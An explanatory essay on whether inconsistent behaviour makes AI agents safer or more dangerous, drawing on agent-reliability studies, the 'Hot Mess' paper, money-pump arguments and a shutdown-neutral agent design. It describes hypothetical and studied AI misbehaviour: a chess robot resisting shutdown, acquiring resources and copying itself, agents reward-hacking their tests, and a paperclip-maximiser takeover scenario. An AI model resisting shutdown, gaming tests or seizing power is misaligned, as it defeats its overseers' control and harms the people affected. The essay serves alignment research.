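# Does incoherence make AI agents safer or more dangerous?

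## What incoherence means and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or sending emails, instead of only producing text for a person to read. Such agents often behave inconsistently. Suppose a company asks an agent ten times to find and merge the duplicate entries in a customer database. It does the job correctly nine times, but the tenth time, with the same instructions and data, it deletes the whole table. AI safety researchers disagree about whether behaviour like this is reassuring or alarming. An agent that cannot reliably do a simple job seems unlikely to carry out a long plan against its owners, which may be reassuring. But the data is still lost, nobody predicted the deletion, and the next agent may control something more important than a list of customers.

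Real agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) measures this on OSWorld, a set of tasks carried out on an ordinary desktop computer. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent all ten times, so roughly four in ten tasks were ones it could solve but not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, did better, succeeding in 70 percent of single attempts and solving 61 percent of the tasks on all three attempts.

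### Why runs of the same agent differ

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop. The language model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then calls a tool, which is any function the surrounding program offers it, such as a web search, a file editor or an email account. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the record, and the model chooses again. A run is one attempt at the task, from start to finish.

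Much of the variation between runs comes from how a language model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model then uses the text so far, including the drawn token, to compute the next set of probabilities, so an unlikely draw early on can change everything after it. The agent in the database example might nearly always issue a merge command when it finds a duplicate, but very occasionally issue a delete command instead, leaving every later step to start from a damaged database.

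Operators can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the program take the most probable token every time. Runs still differ, partly because computer chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with the load on the server. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and found low consistency of outcomes across all of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller models at temperature zero and also removed the effects of server load. Two of the models became more reliable and one became less so, but all three were still less likely to succeed in all of three attempts than in a single attempt.

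Some of the inconsistency comes from vague instructions rather than noise in the agent. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to specify what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent. With the vaguer wording, the agent could interpret the same request in different reasonable ways on different attempts, but the test accepted only one interpretation. An observer who saw only the pass and fail marks would attribute the variation to chance.

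### Three senses of coherence

People in this debate use "coherence" in at least three senses, and much of their disagreement comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

In rational choice theory, an agent's preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. An observer can then describe the agent as maximising one utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each possible outcome. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences, because no assignment of scores to the three drinks can reproduce these preferences. An agent can be coherent without being clever or having sensible preferences.

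A different sense of incoherence concerns the errors a model makes when it repeats a task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which differs between runs. It defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of zero, while a model whose mistakes are spread across the options has a high error-incoherence. The database agent's error-incoherence is also high, at about nine tenths on the squared-error version of the measure, if a success counts as one and a failure as zero.

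Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that errs once in a million attempts can score near the top of the scale, and one that is always wrong in the same way scores at the bottom. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that *The Hot Mess of AI* slid between its technical measure and the everyday meaning of "incoherent". It pointed out that a broken model which gives every input the same answer would count as extremely coherent. One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence", though it still uses the bare word "incoherence" in places, as does its abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted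 it.

Long-task coherence is the ability to keep many actions directed at one goal over a long task. Backlund and Petersson built Vending-Bench to measure it. In their simulation, an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the money. Each step is easy, but it is hard to stay on task through several months of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models they tried in early 2025, finished its five runs with an average net worth of about $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Researchers have since built longer and harder tests of the same kind. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a successor to Vending-Bench that covers a simulated year, a version in which several agents compete, and others with online stores and a supermarket.

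A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat reacts to the same temperature in the same way every time, and an observer can trivially describe its behaviour as pursuing a set temperature, but it does not plan. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, classed the thermostat as highly coherent in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. In the LessWrong discussion of that essay, one commenter replied that such a device only looks as if it has a goal in a narrow set of circumstances. If someone opens a window in January, the thermostat will run the heating all day, because it has no way to find out that closing the window would work better.

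A large company, by contrast, can be very capable even when its parts work together poorly. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one participant judged that Google is less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable. Departments duplicate one another's work, managers pursue conflicting aims, and it would be hard to write down one utility function for the whole. Yet such a company can keep a project going for a decade, which takes far more long-task coherence than any one employee could manage. The same participant proposed calling how well the parts of a thing work together, compared with how well they could, "relative coherence", and how much the thing can bring together at all "absolute coherence". Growth can reduce relative coherence while increasing absolute coherence, and only absolute coherence bears directly on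 what the company can do to its competitors.

Language models provide the most important case here, a system that behaves differently from run to run but still acts purposefully within each. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run on Vending-Bench, the agent tracked its stock and average daily sales, identified the bestsellers, worked out that weekends were busier and ordered accordingly. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it assumed that orders had arrived before they had, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It also misread the rules, believing that the business had failed after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It then searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary executive team and gave formal notice that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact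 the FBI.

Anyone comparing the two runs would call the model inconsistent. But the steps of the bad run are fairly consistent with each other, because each follows from a false premise that the agent never checked. Someone who saw only that run would describe an agent pursuing a fixed aim with some determination. Error-incoherence therefore doesn't determine how an agent behaves after a run goes wrong. An agent that competently pursued a different harmful objective each day would be dangerous every day, even though its errors would look random across a month of runs.

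A consistent agent does not necessarily behave well. Rabanser and colleagues' formula for outcome consistency gives 1 both to an agent that always succeeds and to one that always fails, but 0.64 to one that succeeds nine times in ten. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own chances of success while pursuing goals its user does not share.

### Misalignment, accidents and catastrophes

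That last possibility is misalignment. Hägele and colleagues describe misalignment risk as the concern that an AI will pursue, with superhuman competence, a goal other than the one its creators meant to give it. In the scenario that worries people most, the AI seizes power because power is useful for almost any goal. Many writers also use "misalignment" more loosely, for any unwanted behaviour that comes from the system's own tendencies, and in that sense an incoherent agent can be misaligned too.

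Goal misspecification occurs when developers train a system towards an objective that differs from the one they intended. A firm that wants its customers' problems solved might reward a support agent for every enquiry it closes, and so train it to close enquiries instead. Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the automatic tests and returns the expected answers without fixing the underlying fault. Both failures tend to repeat from run to run, so they count as bias. *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that capable systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, but it explicitly excepts badly chosen goals that developers trained into the system. It concludes that goal misspecification and reward hacking deserve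 relatively more attention.

An accident, by contrast, is harm that does not result from the AI's steady pursuit of a goal. The term describes how the harm comes about, not how large it is. In their summary of the paper, Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. This accident is also a catastrophe. Conversely, a coding agent that games its tests may pursue its goal steadily and do harm that takes up only an afternoon of its owner's time. People in this debate often pair "misaligned goal" with "catastrophe" and "incoherence" with "mishap", which assumes an answer to one of the points in dispute.

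An average can also hide how severe an agent's failures are, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety scores out of their overall reliability figure. An agent could behave safely 99 percent of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent. They also argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect unchecked.

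### The two questions

The disagreement about incoherence and safety is over whether capable AI will be incoherent and, if so, whether the incoherence lowers the risk. People often treat these questions as one, but someone can answer yes to either and no to the other. The discussion of Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* includes doubts about both. One reader was unconvinced that a superintelligence would lack coherence at all. On the second question, the page has a parody of a person who feels safe because advanced AI will be "an extremely powerful machine that has various conflicting goals".

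There are four views on these questions. The first is that capable AI will be coherent, because developers train for coherence, markets reward it, and an incoherent agent wastes resources. The second, the hot-mess view, named after Sohl-Dickstein's essay, is that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, so AI failures will mostly be accidents. The third is that power matters more than coherence, and that an AI much more powerful than people could ruin them without pursuing any particular goal. The fourth is that unpredictability is itself the danger, because an agent that has behaved well over many runs may still behave badly on the next.

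Supporters of the coherence view and of the hot-mess view disagree about whether capable AI will be coherent, but they can agree that incoherence would make a takeover harder. For example, a commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* expects training and competition to favour coherent systems, but grants that the less coherent ones "will struggle to take over the world". The other two camps dispute that incoherence makes AI safer, and their arguments don't depend on a forecast of how coherent AI will become.

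## The view that capable AI will be coherent, and its basis in decision theory

### The argument from exploitation

The case for expecting coherent AI is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it would try to stop people switching it off. More computers and energy would let it play more and better chess, so it would try to acquire them, and nothing in its goal would make it avoid hurting people. Omohundro expected it to break into other machines and copy itself onto them.

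The robot is dangerous in this way only if it pursues chess steadily. Omohundro thought it would, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle, using up time and energy. Competitors in a market also look for irrationalities in one another that they can profit from, and natural selection favours animals that exploit the irrational behaviour of other species. Competitors create pressure to fix only the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, but an AI that could inspect and rewrite its own program would have a reason to remove every weakness it could find, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

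In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In one of his examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She swaps the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she had refused every trade. Her trades fit no fixed exchange rate, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded an orange away for two. Yudkowsky held that any agent whose choices fit no consistent set of values is giving up something it wants for nothing.

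He applied this to AI with some caution. In a complicated world, no agent can compute perfectly coherent choices. But a machine much more intelligent than people might go in circles only in ways that people could not notice, and so would look coherent to them.

Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), reconstructs the argument from three premises. The first is that any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory can be exploited through a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that highly capable AI will not be exploitable in this way. Together, these imply that such an AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. The third is that knowing this helps people predict what the AI will do, for instance that it will seek power. Bales rejects all three premises as they stand but thinks weaker versions can be defended.

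### What the expected utility theorem proves

Expected utility theory is about choices between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of water. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, named after the mathematician and the economist who proved it, uses four axioms about an agent's preferences between prospects:

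- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble between A and some third prospect C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers the certain B when the chance of C is high enough.

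According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if an observer can assign a number u(o) to every outcome o so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a prospect X is

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o in X. In words, the observer multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

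A small example shows where the numbers come from. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The observer sets the utility of tea at 1 and of water at 0, then looks for the gamble between tea and water that the agent likes as much as a guaranteed cup of coffee. Continuity and completeness ensure that there is one. If that gamble gives a 70 percent chance of tea, the utility of coffee is 0.7. Independence then lets the observer replace coffee with this gamble wherever coffee appears, so a coin flip between coffee and water has a utility of 0.35, and the agent must like it as much as a 35 percent chance of tea. The observer can assign a utility to every prospect in this way.

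The agent doesn't need to know these numbers. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Setting aside options too large for his budget, he must spend as if he had put one price on a life, such as $500,000, even if he would be horrified to name it. Otherwise he could save more people by moving money between uses.

The theorem shows that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent. It contains nothing about losses or rivals, so it does not by itself imply that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that it does.

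### A money pump for cyclic preferences

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. The academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean allows each change for a $20 bribe. After three bribes, the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

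An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. Anyone who reaches the third trade with these preferences will accept it and end up with the full professorship, minus the bribes. The academic prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so they would accept the first trade and refuse the second.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight leads to the loss. The dean first asks for $20 to let the academic keep the full professorship. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate professorship, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant professorship. The academic would accept the last offer, swapping the full professorship for the assistant one. Foreseeing this, the academic would treat the second offer as a choice between associate and assistant, and take the associate professorship. So refusing to pay at the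 start leads to an associate professorship, which the academic likes less than a full professorship minus $20. The academic therefore pays, although refusing all three offers would have kept the full professorship without paying.

Yudkowsky gives a similar argument for independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin flip that leaves the player with nothing on tails. Suppose a switch, set to the $1 million option, determines which gamble the player will face if the coin lands heads. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands heads, the player then pays another penny to move it back.

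*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, disputes this, arguing that dropping independence does not make an agent irrational or exploitable. It cites work on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything. Such an agent would pay the first penny and then leave the switch alone, so its penny would buy the gamble it wanted when it made the plan.

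### A money pump for incomplete preferences

The argument depends heavily on completeness, because Gustafsson's defence of the other axioms assumes it. Suppose a tenant has a city flat at £900 a month (A), could move to a country cottage (B), and can't say which is better. If the tenant were exactly indifferent, any small change to either option would settle the matter. But many people in this position would still be torn if the flat's rent rose to £920 (A-minus). They prefer A to A-minus, but have no preference between either of these and B. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness. Having to choose doesn't close the gap, because the tenant can choose arbitrarily.

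A landlord could try to profit from this by offering to swap the flat for the cottage, and then the cottage for the same flat at £920. The tenant might accept both swaps, since neither means giving up a home the tenant prefers, and would then be paying £20 a month more for a flat that was available at £900. But unlike the academic's preferences, the tenant's don't force this result. They also allow the tenant to stay in the cottage, so the landlord can't count on a profit.

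The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down, which makes such a loss impossible. A tenant who has given up the £900 flat for the cottage refuses the £920 flat, because it is worse than the £900 one, and stays in the cottage. This doesn't go against the tenant's preferences, since the tenant had none between the cottage and the £920 flat. The cottage is also not worse than the £900 flat the tenant gave up.

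To avoid losses, an agent following the policy also has to know all the offers in advance and reason backwards from them, as Alice's fruit trades show. Suppose that she has no exchange rate between apples and oranges, and considers one basket better than another only if it has more of one fruit and no less of the other. After her first two trades, she has two apples and two oranges. The third trade would give her five apples and one orange. The policy tells her to refuse it, because she turned down eight apples and one orange at the start. But if she had skipped the second trade and accepted the third, she would have three apples and two oranges, which is better than what she has now. Thornley assumes that the agent has this foreknowledge and can reason backwards. Otherwise, he argues, a loss may come from the agent's ignorance rather than from its preferences, and even an expected utility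 maximiser can sell too early if it doesn't know that a better offer is coming. He later became less sure that foreknowledge was a reasonable assumption when predicting the behaviour of advanced AI.

Gustafsson holds that a rational choice depends only on the options an agent still has, not on those it has already turned down. Once the tenant is in the cottage, the £900 flat is gone, and refusing the £920 flat because of it is like honouring a sunk cost. If so, the tenant's mistake must have been the first swap, which risked leaving the tenant with something worse than the flat and couldn't lead to anything the tenant preferred to it. A cautious tenant would therefore refuse that swap and avoid the pump.

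He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. In terms of the flat and the cottage, the landlord's offers come in this order:

1. The tenant can accept the flat at £920 and hear no more offers.
2. A tenant who refuses can have the flat at £940.
3. A tenant who refuses again can have the cottage.
4. A tenant who refuses all of these chooses between the cottage at a higher rent and the original flat at £900.

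The tenant has no preference in the final choice and might choose either option. Refusing the cottage at the third offer therefore risks getting the same cottage at a higher rent, with no chance of anything the tenant likes better, so a cautious tenant would accept. The second offer is then a choice between the flat at £940 and the cottage, and the tenant might again choose either. So refusing the first offer risks paying £940 for the flat, and cannot lead to anything the tenant prefers to the flat at £920. The tenant accepts £920, although refusing every offer and then choosing the original flat would have kept the rent at £900.

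Thornley's policy also avoids this pump. A tenant who follows it would never accept the £940 flat after refusing the £920 one, or the more expensive cottage after refusing the cheaper one. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the cheaper cottage or the £900 flat. Neither is worse than the £920 flat, so the tenant has no reason to pay.

The two philosophers are answering somewhat different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and argues separately against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. A forecast about AI depends only on what capable systems will actually do, and a developer could build an agent that keeps a record of what it has refused. An agent that loses money without such a policy also has an incentive to adopt one, the same incentive that Omohundro expected to make agents coherent. Pressure to avoid exploitation could therefore produce a system that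 follows Thornley's policy and still has incomplete preferences. Bales, who is concerned with modelling AI behaviour, suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does succeed, but he doesn't develop the point.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley objects more broadly to a claim he found in many papers and posts on AI safety, that mathematical theorems show an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. He went through the theorems people cite and argued that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, so an agent could have consistent beliefs about the weather and still have no preference between a flat and a cottage.

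The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved, comes closest to justifying expected utility. Yudkowsky called it the real argument but said he did not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He described his own examples as intuitive reasons to think that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. A reviewer on the essay's LessWrong page complained that critics keep attacking the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the reviewer did not consider the main one.

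The complete class theorem is about policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Suppose the world can be in one of two states, rain or sunshine. Each policy has two scores, one for each state, which give its position as a point on a graph. A policy is dominated if another scores higher in one state and no lower in the other. The undominated policies lie along the upper edge of the set of points. If the agent can mix policies at random, then for any undominated policy there is a straight line that touches the edge at that policy without cutting through the set. The slope of this line gives a ratio of probabilities for rain and sunshine, and the policy maximises expected utility under those probabilities. So the theorem derives the agent's probabilities from its choice of an undominated policy, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities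 as given.

But the observer needs a number for how good each result is to draw the graph. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over results are already complete and transitive, which makes such numbers possible. No such numbers can represent the preferences of an agent with preferential gaps, so the observer can't plot the points or draw the line. Thornley concluded that the theorem can't show that agents must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

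Defenders of coherence theorems replied that money pumps could supply what was missing. They argued that one pump rules out cyclic preferences and another exploits any gap in an agent's preferences. If the agent can't compare two goods, it won't object to swapping them, so the second pump swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a cycle. They concluded that the two pumps and the complete class theorem together give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity, and that his policy defeats the second.

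One critic replied that Thornley had exaggerated the disagreement, because any description of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some assumptions, and earlier critics had already pointed out that these theorems assume an agent has preferences. Thornley and this critic ended up agreeing about the mathematics. They also agreed that coherence arguments alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, because someone must first argue that the AI will have goals.

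Defenders of the coherence argument objected more fundamentally that an agent can be incoherent and still avoid dominated strategies only if it barely has preferences. A rock never pursues a dominated strategy, because it doesn't want anything. If the only incoherent agents that avoid exploitation are partway between a rock and a person, we can learn little from them about a machine powerful enough to shape the future. The defenders asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but doesn't pursue dominated strategies.

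Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong comparison because an observer can describe it as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He asked his critics to imagine an agent, as powerful as they liked, that preferred A to A-minus but had a gap between each of these and B. The version of Alice who wants more of both fruits but has no exchange rate is an example. If she knows the offers in advance, she can finish with any of four baskets: eleven apples, eight apples and an orange, three apples and two oranges, or three oranges. She can't reach any basket that she prefers to one of these. She could plan for years and acquire every orchard in the country and still have no exchange rate between apples and oranges.

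This answers the objection that such agents must be weak, but leaves open how much they differ from expected utility maximisers. One suggestion in the debate was that an agent with gaps might behave as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function at the start of a game and then stuck to it. If so, it would resemble the agent in the earlier example that competently pursues a different objective each day. Thornley granted that an agent with a single gap would differ only slightly from an expected utility maximiser, but argued that one with many gaps could behave quite differently.

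### What coherence costs and what it predicts

Bales objects that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity, an objection that doesn't depend on completeness. The nearest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion. This looks odd, but the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, because the penny always reduces the risk. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad would behave like this, and it isn't obvious that anyone could exploit it. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

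He objects to the second premise, that capable AI will avoid exploitation, on the grounds that avoiding it may not be worthwhile. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each member may be consistent. Fierce competition hasn't driven boards to abandon majority voting, so either nobody exploits the cycles or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

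To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, someone must know about it and have the goods to trade. Most people who take advantage of others use different means, such as lies, better information or the threat of force, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into, say, better financial forecasts. If the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, computing the choice with the highest expected utility becomes intractable, and even approximating it closely takes computing power.

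An AI with cyclic preferences might prefer not to have a more coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could train a replacement that prefers A to C. The replacement would sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which the first AI would consider a change for the worse. So Omohundro's self-improving machine doesn't always have a reason to remove the cycles in its preferences.

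The third premise has a problem, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. An observer can explain this apparent money pump by saying that the agent values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, so it gets what it wants each time. More simply, the observer can assign a utility of 1 to the exact actions the agent performed and 0 to everything else. A robot that only twitches then maximises expected utility, and so does the chess robot as it breaks into a data centre.

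Gustafsson blocks such redescriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally care about the difference. This restriction is plausible for people, but we can't assume that an AI will care only about what philosophers consider reasonable. Its training might well give it preferences that depend on the time or on its own actions.

Coherence alone is therefore not enough to predict that an AI will seek power. Bales suggests that researchers would also have to show what kind of utility function an AI is likely to have, perhaps by studying current training methods. The chess robot wants to win as many games as possible, at any time and in any place, and more resources would help with nearly any goal of this kind. A robot that only wants to win one game this afternoon has equally coherent preferences but much less use for extra resources such as a second data centre.

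### The pressures that remain

A weaker claim doesn't need the theorem. It is the title of a 2021 essay by Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher: *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior*. Such a force can act on an agent without ever making it perfectly coherent. Bales similarly accepts that losses from exploitation are likely to push AI towards expected utility maximisation, but leaves open how close it will get.

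He identifies several sources of this pressure. Developers work to make their systems more competent, keeping and improving the best ones and dropping the others. Customers likewise spend their money on the best systems. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, by generating training data or finding better training methods. An agent that keeps undoing its own work will do badly at every stage of this process. The company in the earlier database example would soon replace an agent that merged duplicates in the morning and separated them again in the afternoon.

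Omohundro relied most on self-correction. He expected an AI to examine its own program and repair the inconsistencies it found. This now looks like the least certain of the pressures toward coherence. Bales doubts that AI will necessarily modify itself this way, and puts more weight on what developers and markets do.

These pressures act only where incoherence leads to some loss. They should make an agent most consistent in situations it often meets, in training or in use, and where people can exploit it. Yudkowsky's point about appearances has some force, since an AI that had learned to avoid every exploit people could find would look coherent to them. But little would correct its preferences about unfamiliar situations or about goods that nobody trades. Much of the pressure is also towards long-task coherence rather than preference coherence. A customer who pays an agent to finish a project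 will not notice, or care, whether its preferences between two ways of arranging the files are complete. And if the hot-mess view is right, greater intelligence itself tends to make agents less coherent.

Thornley thinks that people who build the most powerful agent they can, with little understanding of it, might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He denies only that an agent that starts with incomplete preferences would have to complete them to avoid losses. If he is right, developers may be able to choose which kind of agent they get.

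### Incomplete preferences as a safety design

Thornley has proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they will not resist shutdown. Such an agent would have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

Omohundro's chess robot shows how this would work. Suppose its operators will shut it down either at noon, by which time it can win 10 games, or at midnight, by which time it can win 1,000. A robot of Thornley's kind prefers 11 wins to 10 if it stops at noon either way, and 1,000 to 999 if it stops at midnight either way. But it has no preference between any noon outcome and any midnight outcome. This lack of preference has to be a gap, because exact indifference couldn't produce the same pattern. If the robot were indifferent between 10 wins by noon and 1,000 by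 midnight, and also between 11 by noon and 1,000 by midnight, transitivity would make it indifferent between 10 and 11 wins by noon, and it would have no reason to win the extra game.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the operators will press the off button at noon. The robot can reduce this to one chance in ten by blocking the button, but the effort will leave it with one win fewer whenever it stops. An ordinary robot that maximises expected wins compares 505 without blocking (half of 10 plus half of 1,000) with 900 after blocking (a tenth of 9 plus nine tenths of 999), so it blocks the button. Thornley's robot considers each shutdown time separately. Blocking leaves it with 9 wins instead of 10 if it stops at noon, and 999 instead of 1,000 if it stops at midnight. Blocking is worse in both cases, and the robot does not treat the better chance of running until midnight as a reason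 to block, so it leaves the button alone.

This reasoning rules out resistance only when the robot would have to give something up to resist. The design also does not stop the robot from doing harm before anyone reaches the button. Developers would have to train the gap into a system reliably and keep it there despite other pressures towards complete preferences.

The policy that protects the robot from money pumps could also cause trouble. Suppose the robot has turned down a chance to stop at noon with 10 wins, and must now choose between stopping at noon with 9 and running until midnight with 500. The policy requires it to keep running, because stopping at noon with 9 wins is worse than the option it turned down. The robot still has no preference about when it stops, but its earlier choice makes it act as if it had one.

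Such an agent would depart from preference coherence where its designers had chosen. On every run, it would play to win whatever the shutdown time, and would be unwilling to give anything up for a later one. When it could choose a shutdown time freely, it might pick noon on one run and midnight on the next. An observer who only compared runs might find this intended variation as erratic as the behavior of the database agent that occasionally deletes a table.

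## The view that AI will fail by accident, not by pursuing a wrong goal

Thornley's robot would be inconsistent by design. In the 2023 essay that gave the hot-mess view its name, Sohl-Dickstein argued that highly intelligent AI will probably be inconsistent whether anyone wants it or not, and that people should therefore worry less about a takeover.

### The assumption behind the takeover scenario

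The essay sets out the usual argument for expecting catastrophe from misaligned AI in four steps:

1. Researchers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest people.
2. Further improvement, by researchers or by the machines themselves, will produce machines much more intelligent than any person or institution.
3. These machines will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their makers programmed or trained them to pursue.
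4. If that goal differs even slightly from what people value, the result will be disastrous, because seizing power is a useful step in many plans for a machine that is able to do it.

In the standard example, the owner of a paperclip company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth in paperclip factories.

Sohl-Dickstein objects to the third step because it assumes that a more intelligent machine will also devote its intelligence to a single goal, and do so more consistently than any person or institution ever has. He calls this supercoherence. Suppose the paperclip AI built factories one day, dismantled them for scrap the next, and then moved on to an unrelated project. It might do each of these brilliantly, but it would not cover the Earth in paperclips or anything else.

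He doubts the assumption partly because of how people behave. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans, and it isn't clear that smarter people do this less. Language models gave him a similar impression. When one did something unexpected, it was usually an ill-conceived action and almost never the pursuit of some other well-defined goal. A small change in the prompt's wording or in the random draws could have led to different behaviour. He was writing in March 2023, when people mostly used these models to produce text rather than to act.

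Sohl-Dickstein's more general reason is that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint on a system. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so there is little to constrain. An AI that can write code, send emails and spend money can work against itself in far more ways, and a supercoherent one would have to avoid them all. He therefore expects the constraint to become harder to satisfy as systems become more intelligent, and so more complex.

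Training an AI system to optimise an objective doesn't guarantee that it will be coherent, because people mostly use the trained model in situations where that objective no longer applies. Predicting the next word of a web page, for example, has little in common with most of what people ask a language model to do. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, the objective often isn't fixed. A common method trains one model to act and another to evaluate how well the first is doing, so what each model is trained to do changes as the other learns.

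These considerations suggest that intelligence doesn't necessarily make agents coherent. The hot-mess theory goes further and holds that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. Some of its critics also denied that the usual argument depends on supercoherence. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was already planning for AI systems about as messy as humans, at least at first.

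### The survey of intelligence and coherence

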